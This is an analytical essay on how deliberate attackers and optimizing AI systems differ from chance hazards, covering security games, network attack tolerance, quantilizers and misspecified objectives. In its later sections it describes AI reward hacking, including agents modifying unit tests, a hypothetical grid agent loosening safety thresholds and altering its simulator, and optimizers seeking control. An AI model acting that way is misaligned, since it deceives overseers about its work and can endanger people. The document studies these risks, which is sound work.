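Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, worked out how a defender should divide money among sites, assuming that each unit of spending at a site reduces the damage there by a fixed amount. They found that it is best to concentrate the money where it does the most good if the threat is chance, and to spread it so as to reduce the damage at the worst site or sites if the threat is an attacker. Neither policy matches the common practice of dividing the money in proportion.

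The five sites show why. Suppose the city has 65 units of money to spend, and each unit prevents one death if the site it protects is hit. The earthquake's expected toll is then 23 however the city divides the money. The attacker's toll is 40 if all the money goes to the stadium, but 37.5 if the city divides it so that an attack on the stadium or the station would kill the same number. Dividing the money in proportion to the possible deaths would raise the attacker's toll to 64, at the stadium. If each unit instead prevented two deaths at the market, the city should protect the market first against earthquakes, which would take ten units and lower the expected toll to 21. But the attacker's toll would then be at least 42.5, because only 55 units would be left for the stadium and the station.

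Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, proved that in some games where the two sides value targets differently, a defender who moves first should still level down the worst sites, making the attacker's best available result as poor as possible. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, also analysed spending that protects every site at once, such as border defence and intelligence, and threats that are partly deliberate and partly natural. In public health, for example, the same hospitals have to deal with bioterrorism and new diseases.

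Unlike money, a single guard team can't be divided between sites. Suppose the city has one team that prevents all deaths wherever it is on duty. If the team always guards the stadium, the attacker kills 40 people at the station. If it guards the stadium with probability 5/7 and the station with probability 2/7, an attacker who knows these odds but not the day's posting can expect to kill only about 29 people at either site. This is an example of what researchers call a security game, in which the defender commits to a plan and the attacker responds to it. Korzhyk and Yin describe IRIS, an application of these games that the US Federal Air Marshals Service uses to assign armed marshals to commercial flights.

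Defences can also change how hard an attacker tries. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, let the attacker choose a level of effort and found that stronger defences can either raise or lower it. One formula that fits their assumptions makes the chance of damage a/(a + d), where a is the attacker's effort and d is the defender's spending. If the attacker gains 100 from success and loses 1 for each unit of effort, the attacker does best with an effort of 10√d − d. When d rises from 4 to 25, the attacker compensates by increasing effort from 16 to 25. The chance of damage falls from 80% to 50%, but would have fallen to 39% if effort had stayed the same. Raising d to 64 makes the attack less worthwhile, so effort drops back to 16 and the chance of damage falls to 20%, and at a d of 100 the attacker gives up.

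Earthquakes don't react to a city's preparations, so the return on that spending is easier to predict than the return on defending against an attacker. Zhuang and Bier assume that the attacker and defender know each other's values and abilities, which they acknowledge is a limitation.

### Risk estimates that an attacker can use

Some analysts have argued that estimating the probability of a terrorist attack is fundamentally similar to estimating that of a flood or an engine failure. They multiply the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by its consequences. Brown and Cox (2011) gave several counterexamples in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*.

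In one example, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker learns of the ranking and avoids the top two, because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they will probably fail. Only the third attack can then happen, so the attacker's knowledge of the ranking has made it wrong. A different attacker, unsure what would work, copies whichever attack the experts consider most likely to succeed. The ranking is then right only because the attacker followed it, and a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

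Secrecy does not solve the problem, because the attacker may learn something the defender does not know. Brown and Cox imagine two attack plans, A with a 30% chance of success and B with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the toll of one plan to 100,000, or of both to 200,000. Since B looks better for the attacker, a standard assessment recommends defending only against B.

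The better defence depends on whether the attacker can find out in advance if B will work. Suppose the attacker can. There is a 60% chance that B will work, in which case the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker tries A. Defending against both then results in 144,000 expected deaths, compared with 180,000 for defending only against B. If the attacker cannot find out, defending only against B is better, with 60,000 expected deaths instead of 120,000.

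This attacker cares only about success, not the number of deaths, which makes the standard recommendation look better than it should. An attacker who wanted deaths and could see the defences would switch from plan B to plan A once the defender had protected against B. The expected death toll from A would then be 300,000, five times that of B. Against that attacker, defending against both plans is far better even if no research is possible.

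In Brown and Cox's example, an attacker who can research both plans attacks only 72% of the time, but every attack succeeds. The chance of a successful attack is therefore also 72%, the same as when the attacker can research only B and higher than the 60% without research. Brown and Cox also suggest that better information for attackers may reduce the threat, but here it reduces only the number of attacks.

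### Networks that survive accidents but not attacks

The difference between harm by chance and harm by choice of target depends on how much the death toll would vary between targets. If a strike on any of the five sites would kill 36 people, an attacker who chose the site would kill no more people than an earthquake that hit one at random.

Albert, Jeong and Barabási demonstrated this in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000) with two computer-generated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, all nodes had roughly the same number of links. The other was scale-free, meaning that the number of links per node followed a power law, with many poorly connected nodes and a few hubs. The researchers removed nodes either at random or starting with the best connected, and measured the average length of the shortest path between the remaining nodes.

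In the even network, it made little difference which nodes were removed. In the scale-free network, removing 5% of nodes at random left the average path length unchanged, while removing the best-connected 5% doubled it. That network broke into fragments after the best-connected 18% or so were removed, but shrank only slowly under random removal. A map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes was even more fragile. Removing 2.5% of its nodes at random had no effect, but removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled the average path length, and removing about 3% this way broke the network into fragments.

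Later work qualified both halves of this result. Link, LaViolette and colleagues, in *Parameters Affecting the Resilience of Scale-Free Networks to Random Failures*, found that many such networks are not very robust to random failures. When they deleted each node of an Internet-like network with a probability of one half, only about a quarter of the surviving nodes stayed connected in one large cluster. Li, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs*, disputed the popular claim that destroying a few key hubs would splinter the Internet. The core of the physical Internet is a mesh of fast routers with relatively few connections each. The network does not depend on its best-connected routers to stay connected, so an attacker who trusted the simple model would pick the wrong targets.

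The advantage of choosing targets also depends on how much effort each target takes to remove. *Underestimated cost of targeted attacks on complex networks* (Ren, Gleinig and colleagues, 2017) assumes that removing a node takes as much effort as cutting all its links, so hubs take the most. Under this assumption, the standard targeted attacks did no better than random removal, or did worse, on four of the eight networks tested. Choosing targets can still increase the harm, because an algorithm that selected individual links instead of nodes beat random removal on all eight networks, by 45% to 96%. In a power grid of 4,941 nodes, it had to cut only 10% of the links to leave no connected piece larger than 54 nodes.

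The damage from an attack on a network depends on the combination of nodes removed, so removing the largest hubs is not the best attack, even when all nodes are equally hard to remove. The algorithm in *Network dismantling* (2016) broke a Twitter network of 532,000 nodes into pieces of fewer than 1,000 nodes by removing 3.4% of the nodes, while an earlier method had to remove 5.6%. Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard, which means that no known method is guaranteed to solve large cases efficiently. *NetBreaker* (2026), a benchmark for comparing these algorithms, still treats the problem as open to better approximations. The published thresholds therefore show what known methods can do, and the best possible attack may need to remove fewer nodes.

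### Accident and attack in a model of AI agents

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) apply the distinction to a fleet of AI agents that act for financial firms and all run on the same underlying model. They divide a cyber event into a way in, an effect, and a trigger that determines when and where the effect occurs. The event is an accident if the trigger does not depend on how the firms have designed their systems, as when a faulty update reaches every agent. It is an attack if somebody chooses the trigger to do the most harm given that design.

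In their model an attacker maximises

U = λ E[H] − κ − Π

where E[H] is the expected harm, λ is how much the attacker values harm, κ is the cost of the attack, and Π is the expected penalty from being identified and punished. A criminal who wants money has a low λ and a strong fear of punishment. A saboteur has a high λ and may hardly care about Π.

The attacker can strike the shared model or a single outlying target. Striking the shared model does harm M to each of K agents, for a total of MK, and costs c_s plus the penalty Π. The outlying target yields harm v at cost c_p, with a negligible penalty. The shared model is the better target when λMK − c_s − Π is greater than λv − c_p, which happens once the number of agents exceeds

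K* = (c_s + Π − c_p + λv) / (λM)

In the paper's numerical example, the threshold K* is 35.8 agents for the profit-seeker and 4.7 for the saboteur. Nagaraj and Lee stress that their parameters are illustrative, so these numbers are not estimates for any real system. The direction of the effect matters more. A model becomes a more attractive target as more firms rely on it, but the probability of a faulty update need not change. Nagaraj and Lee also expect AI to make attacks cheaper. By their formula, this lowers the threshold only if AI cuts the cost of attacking the shared model by more than it cuts the cost of attacking the outlying target.

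Choosing where to start has a similar effect when harm spreads from agent to agent. Suppose half of the agents form one connected cluster, harm that starts in the cluster reaches all of it, and harm that starts elsewhere barely spreads. An accident that starts at a random agent has a one-in-two chance of starting in the cluster, so it reaches about a quarter of all agents on average. An attacker who deliberately starts in the cluster reaches half.

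Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the history of cyber incidents is a poor guide to the worst one "for incentive reasons rather than small-sample ones". Most past attackers wanted money and avoided the shared systems whose failure would bring governments after them. Their attacks make up most of the record, but the worst losses would come from the few saboteurs who want to cause harm. In the paper's example, 5% of attackers are saboteurs and four in five of their attacks succeed. The worst 4% of outcomes are then all successful attacks on the shared system, regardless of what the profit-seeking attackers do.

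That example does not quite support the conclusion. If 4% of incidents were catastrophes, a record of 50 incidents would have an 87% chance of containing at least one. The record would be uninformative only if saboteurs were much rarer, and then the problem would be a small sample after all. The threshold is a better argument. The paper's profit-seeker never attacks the shared model when there are 35 agents, but always does when there are 36. Data from the 35-agent case, even on a million such attackers, would contain no attack on the shared model and so could not reveal this change. Knowing the attackers' costs and aims would reveal it.

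### What it costs to shift the odds

The model has a more general version, in which the attacker does not pick from a list of targets but changes the probabilities of different amounts of harm. Let P be the original distribution of harm X, and Q the distribution after the attacker has intervened. Nagaraj and Lee make the cost proportional to the relative entropy D(Q‖P), a standard measure of how far Q departs from P. It is the average, under Q, of the logarithm of Q/P, and it is zero if the attacker changes nothing. The attacker chooses Q to maximise

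λ E_Q[X] − (1/δ) D(Q‖P)

where a larger δ means that shifting the odds is cheaper. When the maximum is finite, it is

(1/δ) log E_P[e^(λδX)]

and the attacker reaches it by multiplying the original probability of each outcome by a factor proportional to e^(λδX), which favours the most harmful outcomes.

If P has a power-law tail and harm has no upper limit, there is no finite maximum. The density falls only as a power of x, while e^(λδx) grows exponentially, so the average in the formula is infinite however small δ is.

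A cruder strategy shows why without the integral. Suppose the attacker simply rules out all outcomes below some size s. The relative entropy of doing so is log(1/P(X > s)), which for a power law is a log s − log k. The harm is at least s, so the attacker's net gain is at least

λs − (a log s − log k)/δ

The benefit grows in proportion to s, but the relative entropy required grows only with the logarithm of s, so the gain has no upper limit. With a tail exponent of 0.6 and k set to 1, guaranteeing more than a thousand deaths requires 4.1 units of relative entropy, more than a million requires 8.3, and more than a billion requires 12.4. The gain is unlimited for any tail exponent, so the light tail of terrorism would not cap it. If the tail fell exponentially, the relative entropy required would also grow in proportion to s, and the maximum gain would be finite as long as δ was small enough.

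Real harm always has a limit. If deaths cannot exceed some ceiling, the attacker's gain cannot exceed λ times that ceiling. Nagaraj and Lee therefore conclude that defenders should make the largest harms impossible in advance, for example by not giving an agent the authority to make certain payments.

The cost function is also a strong assumption. Under it, guaranteeing a one-in-a-million outcome takes only twice the resources of guaranteeing a one-in-a-thousand outcome, and there is no reason to think that weapons or diseases follow this rule. The attacker can also only change the odds of outcomes that P already allows. The infinite result therefore shows that if the odds are easy enough to shift, the harm depends mainly on the ceiling and hardly on the historical exponent. It does not show that a real attacker could do unlimited harm.

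### Poor information and symbolic targets

Real attackers often know little about their targets, and many choose ones that are easy to reach or that stand for something they hate. Both facts make the harm from attacks more like the harm from chance events, though not equally.

An attacker with no information picks one of the five sites at random and, like the earthquake, kills 36 people on average. One who recognises the stadium as the worst site one time in five, and otherwise picks at random, kills 49 on average. In networks, a little information can help an attacker much more. In *Stability and topology of scale-free networks under attack and defense strategies*, Gallos, Cohen and colleagues calculated how many nodes an attacker must remove to break up a scale-free network. An attacker removing nodes at random had to remove practically all of them, while one with full knowledge of the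 hubs had to remove about 7%. An attacker with only a 20% chance of hitting one of the best-connected 1% of nodes at each attempt had to remove about 25%. These are idealised networks, and the corrections by Link and Li apply to them too, but the results suggest that an attacker's poor information protects a very unequal system less than one might expect.

The attacker's preferences can matter more, because choosing a target makes harm worse than chance only to the extent that the attacker wants deaths. Someone who attacks one of the offices because of whose office it is kills 10 people, far fewer than the earthquake does on average. This attacker responds to incentives, as the mass killer does, but is not trying to maximise deaths. Terrorists have shifted towards businesses and private individuals as governments have better protected official and military targets. This is evidence that they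 respond to defences, but not that they seek the largest possible death toll.

In the three cases of AI harm, only an AI that aimed at harm would resemble the attacker in the example. A person using AI may learn which site is worst and still prefer the office. An indifferent optimizer would choose a site for some other reason, perhaps its electricity supply.

### Estimating attacks from scenarios

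Insurers have to price terrorism even though past attacks are a poor guide. The magazine CFO reported in 2014 that insurers had far less data on terrorism than on natural catastrophes, and that attackers could respond to their targets' actions. In 2002 the mathematician Gordon Woo built a model for Risk Management Solutions that used game theory to weigh security measures and al-Qaeda's own limitations against the group's wish to carry out the most effective attack. Early models like this helped companies identify "trophy targets" such as the Sears Tower in Chicago, but did not yet focus on how terrorists react to counter-terrorism.

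Woo later put more weight on the chance that the authorities would discover a plot. Large plots involve more people who might give them away, and the firm estimated that a plot with ten participants had only a 5% chance of escaping notice. Other analysts run simulations. They might model a seaport's ships, trains and cargo, add an attack, and repeat it with different security measures to see how much each reduces the damage.

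The US government also asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) quotes a scenario from the 2024 data request of the federal Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. In it, a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT scatters radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The scenario specifies the wind and the contaminated districts, and insurers must estimate property damage, the cost of interrupted business and the claims for injured workers.

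Carpenter and colleagues propose something similar for advanced AI. One group would write detailed scenarios of catastrophes, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate the probability and damage of each, so that nobody judges the probability of a scenario they invented. Decision-makers would then combine the results, and the process would repeat. The aim is to imagine events before they occur.

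This does not depend on a long record of similar disasters, and Nagaraj and Lee likewise favour stress tests based on imposed scenarios over ones fitted to past incidents. But it is easier to estimate the size of a loss from a scenario than its probability. The Atlanta request, for example, covers the loss the bomb would cause but not how likely anyone is to build it. Carpenter and colleagues start from a basic insurance model in which catastrophes arrive at random and each loss is drawn independently from the same distribution. That suits accidents, but for attacks the underwriters would also have to estimate how the probability of each scenario changes when defenders prepare for the others.

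## How close an optimizer comes to the worst achievable outcome

The attacker in the stadium example had five sites to compare and knew how many people a strike on each would kill. Premise 2 of the objection is the much more general claim that an optimizing adversary gets a result near the worst it could achieve, however many plans there are and however hard their effects are to foresee.

### Choosing the deadliest of many plans

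Suppose an agent thinks of N plans, knows how many people each would kill, and carries out the deadliest. Let the plans be independent draws from a base distribution with a power-law tail, and measure deaths in multiples of the smallest toll, so that a single plan kills more than s with probability s^(−a). The chance that none of the N plans kills more than s is

(1 − s^(−a))^N

The median toll of the deadliest plan is the value of s at which this chance is one half. Taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − s^(−a)) = −ln 2. For large N, s^(−a) is small at that point, so ln(1 − s^(−a)) is close to −s^(−a), and the median is about

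(N / ln 2)^(1/a)

Choosing the deadliest of many plans adds far more harm when the tail is heavier. With a tail exponent of 1.4, as for terrorist attacks, one random plan has a median toll of 1.6, and the deadliest of 1,000 has a median toll of about 180. With an exponent of 0.6, roughly that of wars, the medians are 3.2 and 184,000.

The result is different if harm has a limit that ordinary plans often approach. If harm ranges from 0 to 1 and every value is equally likely, the most harmful of N plans averages N/(N + 1). That is 0.999 for 1,000 plans, and another 1,000 plans would add only 0.0005. The shape of the base distribution matters much less here. If very harmful plans were rarer, with a chance of exceeding h of (1 − h)² instead of 1 − h, the worst of 1,000 would still average 0.97. Doubling the limit, however, would double the harm. In this case premise 2 is almost exactly right,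 and an analyst should study the edge of the feasible set rather than the casualty record.

Death tolls have both a heavy tail and a limit. Suppose the smallest toll is one death and the ceiling is 8 billion. An agent has to compare about 600,000 plans to have an even chance of finding one that reaches the ceiling if the tail exponent is 0.6, and about 50 trillion if it is 1.4. An agent that compares only 1,000 plans finds one of the worst 0.1% or so, but with an exponent of 1.4 that plan kills about 180 people. We can't infer the ceiling from the historical exponent, but the exponent affects how much searching it takes to reach it.

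Nobody can estimate N from the historical record, because past attackers had already compared some plans and defenders had stopped others. A good planner also improves a promising plan step by step, as the best network-dismantling algorithms do, and may need far fewer attempts than random guessing. An AI that generated and assessed plans for a human attacker would in effect raise N.

### When the base distribution still sets a limit

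Choosing the best of N plans cannot make any outcome more than N times as likely, because the chance that at least one of N plans leads to it is at most N times the chance that a single plan does. An agent that compares 1,000 plans can raise the chance of a one-in-a-million outcome to at most one in a thousand.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed an agent called a quantilizer around a limit of this sort. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by their likelihood. It ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal and picks at random from the top fraction q. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If q is 0.01, an action that people take one time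 in a million has at most a one-in-10,000 chance of being chosen, however well it serves the goal. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, puts the expected harm at no more than 10 times that of the base distribution when q is 0.1, and 100 times when q is 0.01.

The historical curve remains good evidence about such an agent. If ordinary behaviour kills more than s people with probability s^(−a), a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so with probability at most 100 s^(−a), which has the same exponent. Even if the agent ranks actions by the number of deaths, the tail changes only as if every toll were multiplied by a constant, about 27 when a = 1.4 and about 2,150 when a = 0.6. The cruder attacker in Nagaraj and Lee's model, which rules out all outcomes below some size, is this kind of quantilizer.

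The limit on how much the agent can raise an action's probability disappears as q approaches zero. With q at one in 10,000, an action with a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution can rise to one in 100. With q at one in a million, it can become a certainty. In the extreme, the agent takes the best action that has any probability in the base distribution. Even with q at one in 100, the limit on expected harm is of little use if the base distribution resembles the record of wars, because the limit is 100 times a mean that depends mostly on the size of the worst possible outcome.

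Repetition also weakens the protection, and MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent makes 10,000 decisions, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%, compared with 1% under the base distribution. If a disaster needs three particular steps in a row, and the agent makes each step 100 times as likely, the sequence becomes a million times as likely.

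Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score given to the agent differed from what the designer wanted. In one, the designer wanted a simulated robot to hop forward but rewarded it for leaning forward. A program trained purely on that reward leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers got better true scores than the pure optimizers on all three tasks, although the theory did not guarantee this on two of them. Compared with programs that simply imitated people, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 was clearly better at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. Carey also proved that the method gives the best guarantee only when there is a limit to how far the score can underestimate an action's true value.

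Carey's quantilizers learned by copying only the highest-scoring human demonstrations, which is practical for small games. For more general systems, how to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a proponent of a rival design in a discussion on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought.

### Variables that the objective leaves out

An indifferent optimizer ranks plans by something other than deaths. If its goal is unrelated to deaths, choosing the best of 1,000 plans is no more dangerous than choosing one at random. The median toll is 1.6, compared with 180 when an optimizer chooses the deadliest of the 1,000. Indifference becomes dangerous only if the plans that best serve the goal also tend to be harmful, or if the search reaches plans unlike any in the base distribution.

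*Of myths and moonshine* (2014), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, gives a general reason to expect the goal and the harm to be connected. A system whose objective depends on only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If giving up a little of some other variable frees resources that the objective can use, the optimizer gains by the exchange and loses nothing that its objective depends on. The same is true of the next exchange, so it continues until there is nothing left to give up.

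In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when optimizing only some of the things people value hurts them. In one of their examples, a company designs a system to rank posts for its users. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and values the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, which the example represents by requiring the squares of the four quantities to add up to no more than 100. The system maximizes only advertising revenue and engagement quality.

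Suppose that no number can fall below zero, and that revenue and engagement start at 1 each while diversity and well-being start at 7 each, for a total of 16. Shifting attention towards revenue and engagement raises the total at first, to a maximum of 20 when all four are at 5. But the system optimizes only revenue and engagement, so it continues until they reach about 7.1 each and the other two fall to zero. The total is then about 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

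Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. The proof assumes that more of any attribute always uses up some of a shared resource. Reaching these minimums is not necessarily a disaster, and in the example the total falls only from 16 to 14.1. The loss can be arbitrarily large only if two more conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, which is typically true when each further gain is worth less and uses more of the resource. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

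Human survival can certainly fall far enough, so the question is whether it competes with the AI's goal for resources. People use land, energy and materials, and an AI that always had a use for more of these would have a reason to take them. The theorem's assumption is less obviously true for an AI with a limited task. Russell (2022) went further in *If We Succeed*, writing that a highly competent machine and people's imperfect ability to state their preferences are enough to assure catastrophe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's conditions show that this is too strong as a general claim, because some omissions do little harm.

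The loss also depends on the objective staying fixed. People can avoid it by continually revising the objective to include what currently matters most to them, provided the agent wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react and does not interfere with the revisions. If the agent may waste resources without limit, the only safe policy in the model is to switch it off at once. The agent also avoids the loss if it leaves every attribute omitted from its objective as it was, because each gain on the objective is then a real gain. However, it is hard to make an agent preserve a long list of things that nobody has written down.

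A modest target might seem to avoid the problem. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, considers an AI that makes widgets. If it wants as many as possible, taking over the world is attractive. If it wants exactly 15, it could just run an efficient factory. But suppose it loses the square of any shortfall or excess. Its expected loss is then

(average output − 15)² + variance of output

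An efficient factory removes the first term. To reduce the second, the AI has to prevent accidents, strikes and supply problems, which, according to the post, again gives it a reason to seek control. This incentive is small. If output typically varies by 2 widgets, perfect control gains only 4 points, so even a slight penalty for effort or disruption could outweigh it. No fixed penalty would be enough to deter an AI that wants unlimited widgets.

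A small error in an objective can also have a large effect. In a toy problem from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the designer values only a final goal, which gives a reward of M each time the agent reaches it. The objective mistakenly adds a reward of M/20 for every step the agent spends at a stepping stone on the way. After reaching the final goal, the agent has to spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If that takes 1,000 steps, the final goal yields about M/1,000 per step, so staying at the stepping stone yields about 50 times as much. The best policy for the mistaken objective is to stay there forever and never reach the final goal. Optimization can therefore fail its designer badly, but an agent that stays at a stepping stone need not harm anyone.

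### Random behaviour and competent behaviour

A capable agent may also find plans that ordinary behaviour would never produce. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models this case. In the paper, an objective is consequentialist if it scores only the outcome, not the actions that led to it. The model assumes that a designer specifies such an objective once, in advance. The agent then learns exactly how the world works and picks the plan with the highest expected score.

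Marklund and colleagues compare two agents that know nothing about what people want. One also knows nothing about the world, so it acts more or less at random and leaves things much as they were. The other knows the world perfectly and pursues an arbitrary objective. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot that maximized a randomly chosen function of its camera images would do everything it could to raise that score, and the resulting world might look nothing like ours. Performance counts as catastrophic when its expected value falls below a threshold set between the expected values of these two agents.

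A coding agent that helps run a power grid is a more realistic example. Random changes to the code would do little harm, since nobody would accept them. A competent agent that the operator rewards for reducing outages and passing simulated tests could do much more harm. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent could loosen the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alter the simulator so that the code still passes. The grid would appear more reliable while the risk of a huge blackout grew.

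The model assumes that random behaviour is safe, in the sense that random plans turn out better than random outcomes. This is plausible for a robot that has to learn to walk before it can do any damage, but less so for a system that already controls dangerous machinery, where a few random commands might be enough to cause harm.

The main theorem gives the least information about human preferences that a safe objective must contain. In the paper's simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. If p is the chance that a given outcome turns out to be attainable, u the share of outcomes that are safe and v the chance of safety that the designer requires, the number of bits is at least

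(1/p) × [v log₂(v/u) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − u))]

The bracket measures how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome. The factor 1/p appears because the designer does not know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to achieve. The objective therefore has to rank enough safe outcomes that at least one is attainable. If only one outcome in a million is attainable, it has to rank about a million safe outcomes.

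Marklund and colleagues conclude that the requirement is prohibitive. For the coding agent, an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions. But the theorem's requirement is based on the bits needed to pick out some safe outcome. If safe outcomes are common, this takes far fewer bits than describing one in full. Suppose one outcome in a hundred is safe, one in a million is attainable, and the designer wants an even chance of safety. Under the formula, the designer needs only 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, roughly the text of a short novel. The requirement becomes enormous only if safe outcomes are extremely rare or each outcome is far less likely to be attainable.

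The theorem also assumes that the agent can infer nothing about one outcome's value from another's. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups, and Marklund and colleagues argue that it would still need about as many groups. Real preferences have more structure than this. For example, a rule that nobody should die excludes outcomes in many groups at once, although the original difficulty was turning such a rule into an objective without loopholes.

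Limiting the agent's capability removes the danger in the model and can even make the agent useful. The limited agent chooses a distribution of plans P to maximise

λ × (expected score) − D(P‖P₀)

where P₀ is a uniform choice among the best plans available to someone who knows nothing, D is relative entropy and λ is the strength of optimization. Nagaraj and Lee's attacker faces the same kind of trade-off, except that there the cost of shifting the odds is a fact about the world, while here the designer imposes it. However little information about preferences the designer can supply, there is some objective and some value of λ for which the agent does better than the best random behaviour, as long as some of the plans in P₀ are better than others. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. It shows that a suitable strength exists, but does not tell a designer how to find it.

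### Suboptimal, harmful and catastrophic

An AI that falls short of the best possible result for people may still help them, and one that harms them may do far less than a malicious agent would. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, separate these cases with two reference points. The baseline value is what people get if nobody deploys the AI. The orthogonal value is what they get from a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with their preferences. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η if

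V ≤ baseline − η × (baseline − orthogonal)

so η is the share of the gap between the two that the AI destroys.

The paper calculates both values for a 48-by-48 grid with one position that people want to be near and another that they want to avoid. People have already moved close to the good position and will keep approaching it if left alone. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from where they are now and 3.7 from further progress. The orthogonal value is 0 because a path unrelated to their preferences is as likely to pass near the bad position as the good one. An AI that achieved slightly more than 7.8 would be helpful, even if another could achieve more. An AI that achieved 7 would be harmful but would destroy only a tenth of the gap between the two values, while one that achieved 3.9 would destroy half of it.

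In a second example, a player of the computer game Minecraft has built a city, and the outcome they dread most is a city of buildings shaped like giant spiders. Replacing every block in the world with a random one would destroy the player's city but almost certainly wouldn't create any spider buildings. The player would lose everything they valued, but a malicious opponent could leave them even worse off by building the spider city.

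So premise 2 needs a different standard of comparison for an indifferent optimizer. The best outcome for another goal is rarely the worst one for people, and the orthogonal value is a better guide to how bad it might be. But this matters less if one counts only deaths. A random arrangement of the world's matter contains no living people, and a malicious agent cannot kill more people than there are. An indifferent optimizer could therefore kill as many people as a malicious one, though the malicious one could also make them suffer first.

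The definition does not give the probability that an AI closes most of the gap, and a very large loss is not extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people live in many places and in different circumstances, so some might adapt to even an unprecedented disaster. An argument that AI would cause extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. An adversary would look for survivors, but an indifferent optimizer would stop killing people once the rest no longer affected its goal, unless its activities made the whole planet uninhabitable.

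### Choosing on a faulty forecast

In the deadliest-of-N calculation, the agent knew what each plan would do. If its forecasts are imperfect, the agent has probably overestimated the toll of the plan that looks deadliest. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Suppose each of 1,000 plans would kill 50 people, and the forecasts contain bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of 10. The highest forecast will be about 82 deaths on average, but that plan will still kill 50.

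This gives more protection when the errors have a heavier tail than the harm. Suppose each forecast multiplies the true toll by a random factor that exceeds x with probability 1/x, so the errors have a tail exponent of 1. If harm has an exponent of 1.4, the highest forecasts mostly reflect large errors. The plan with the highest of 1,000 forecasts has a median true toll of only about 5, compared with 180 for an agent with perfect foresight, and searching more plans would never raise that median above 5.7. If harm has an exponent of 0.6, the highest forecasts mostly reflect high true tolls, and the median is about 120,000, compared with 184,000 with perfect foresight. A heavier tail of harm therefore lets an optimizer reach higher tolls and reduces the effect of forecast errors.

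An agent can reduce its errors by testing its plans, much as Brown and Cox's attacker found out in advance which attack would work. Testing is easiest when the agent can try a plan on a small scale or simulate it accurately. It is harder when the plan depends on how governments, hospitals and armies would respond to something they have never seen, and a failed attempt may alert them.

Forecasting errors make an adversary less effective, but errors in an objective can make an indifferent optimizer more harmful. A designer's objective is a kind of forecast of what people will value, and a strong search favours outcomes that the objective overrates. The agent may be right about what its plan will do, while the people affected find the result worse than the objective rated it.

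### Whether current AI systems are maximizers

Developers train AI systems by adjusting them to get higher scores, but the resulting system does not necessarily search for the highest-scoring plan when it acts. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that developers often stop training early and deploy the system with its parameters fixed, and that such a system does not explicitly optimize a consequentialist objective while in use. It may still behave as if it did, and they leave to future work the question of when such a system is safe. So although they claim their results apply to any objective produced by modern AI development, catastrophe follows only if something maximizes that objective well enough.

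Programs that learn in simple environments from a score alone can come close to the worst achievable outcome. The optimizers in Carey's experiments all got high scores by means the designer did not want. One had to drive a car to a finish line but got its reward for being far to the right, so it stayed on the right-hand hill. Another trapped a pinball between two bumpers, where it would bounce indefinitely.

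Large language models start from human text, and developers often penalize them in later training for moving too far from that starting point. This makes them more like the limited agent in Goldilocks' Law than a pure maximizer, and gives some reason to think human behaviour is still a guide to theirs. But the penalty sets no fixed limit like a quantilizer's 1/q. A relative entropy of 13.8 is enough to make a one-in-a-million outcome certain, and many small departures from ordinary behaviour can add up to that much over a long task.

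Some recent evidence shows language models pursuing a score at the expense of its purpose. Marklund and colleagues cite 2026 reports of AI agents that modified unit tests, the small programs that check whether code works, to improve their benchmark results. This is weaker evidence of maximization than it may seem, because human programmers sometimes tamper with tests too. The behaviour may therefore not be rare in the base distribution, and a quantilizer could easily show it. Stronger evidence would be models reliably taking actions that people almost never take whenever those actions raised the score. Marklund and colleagues also note that most known examples of such gaming have been benign. We would expect this from weak optimizers, but also from strong ones with little opportunity to do harm.

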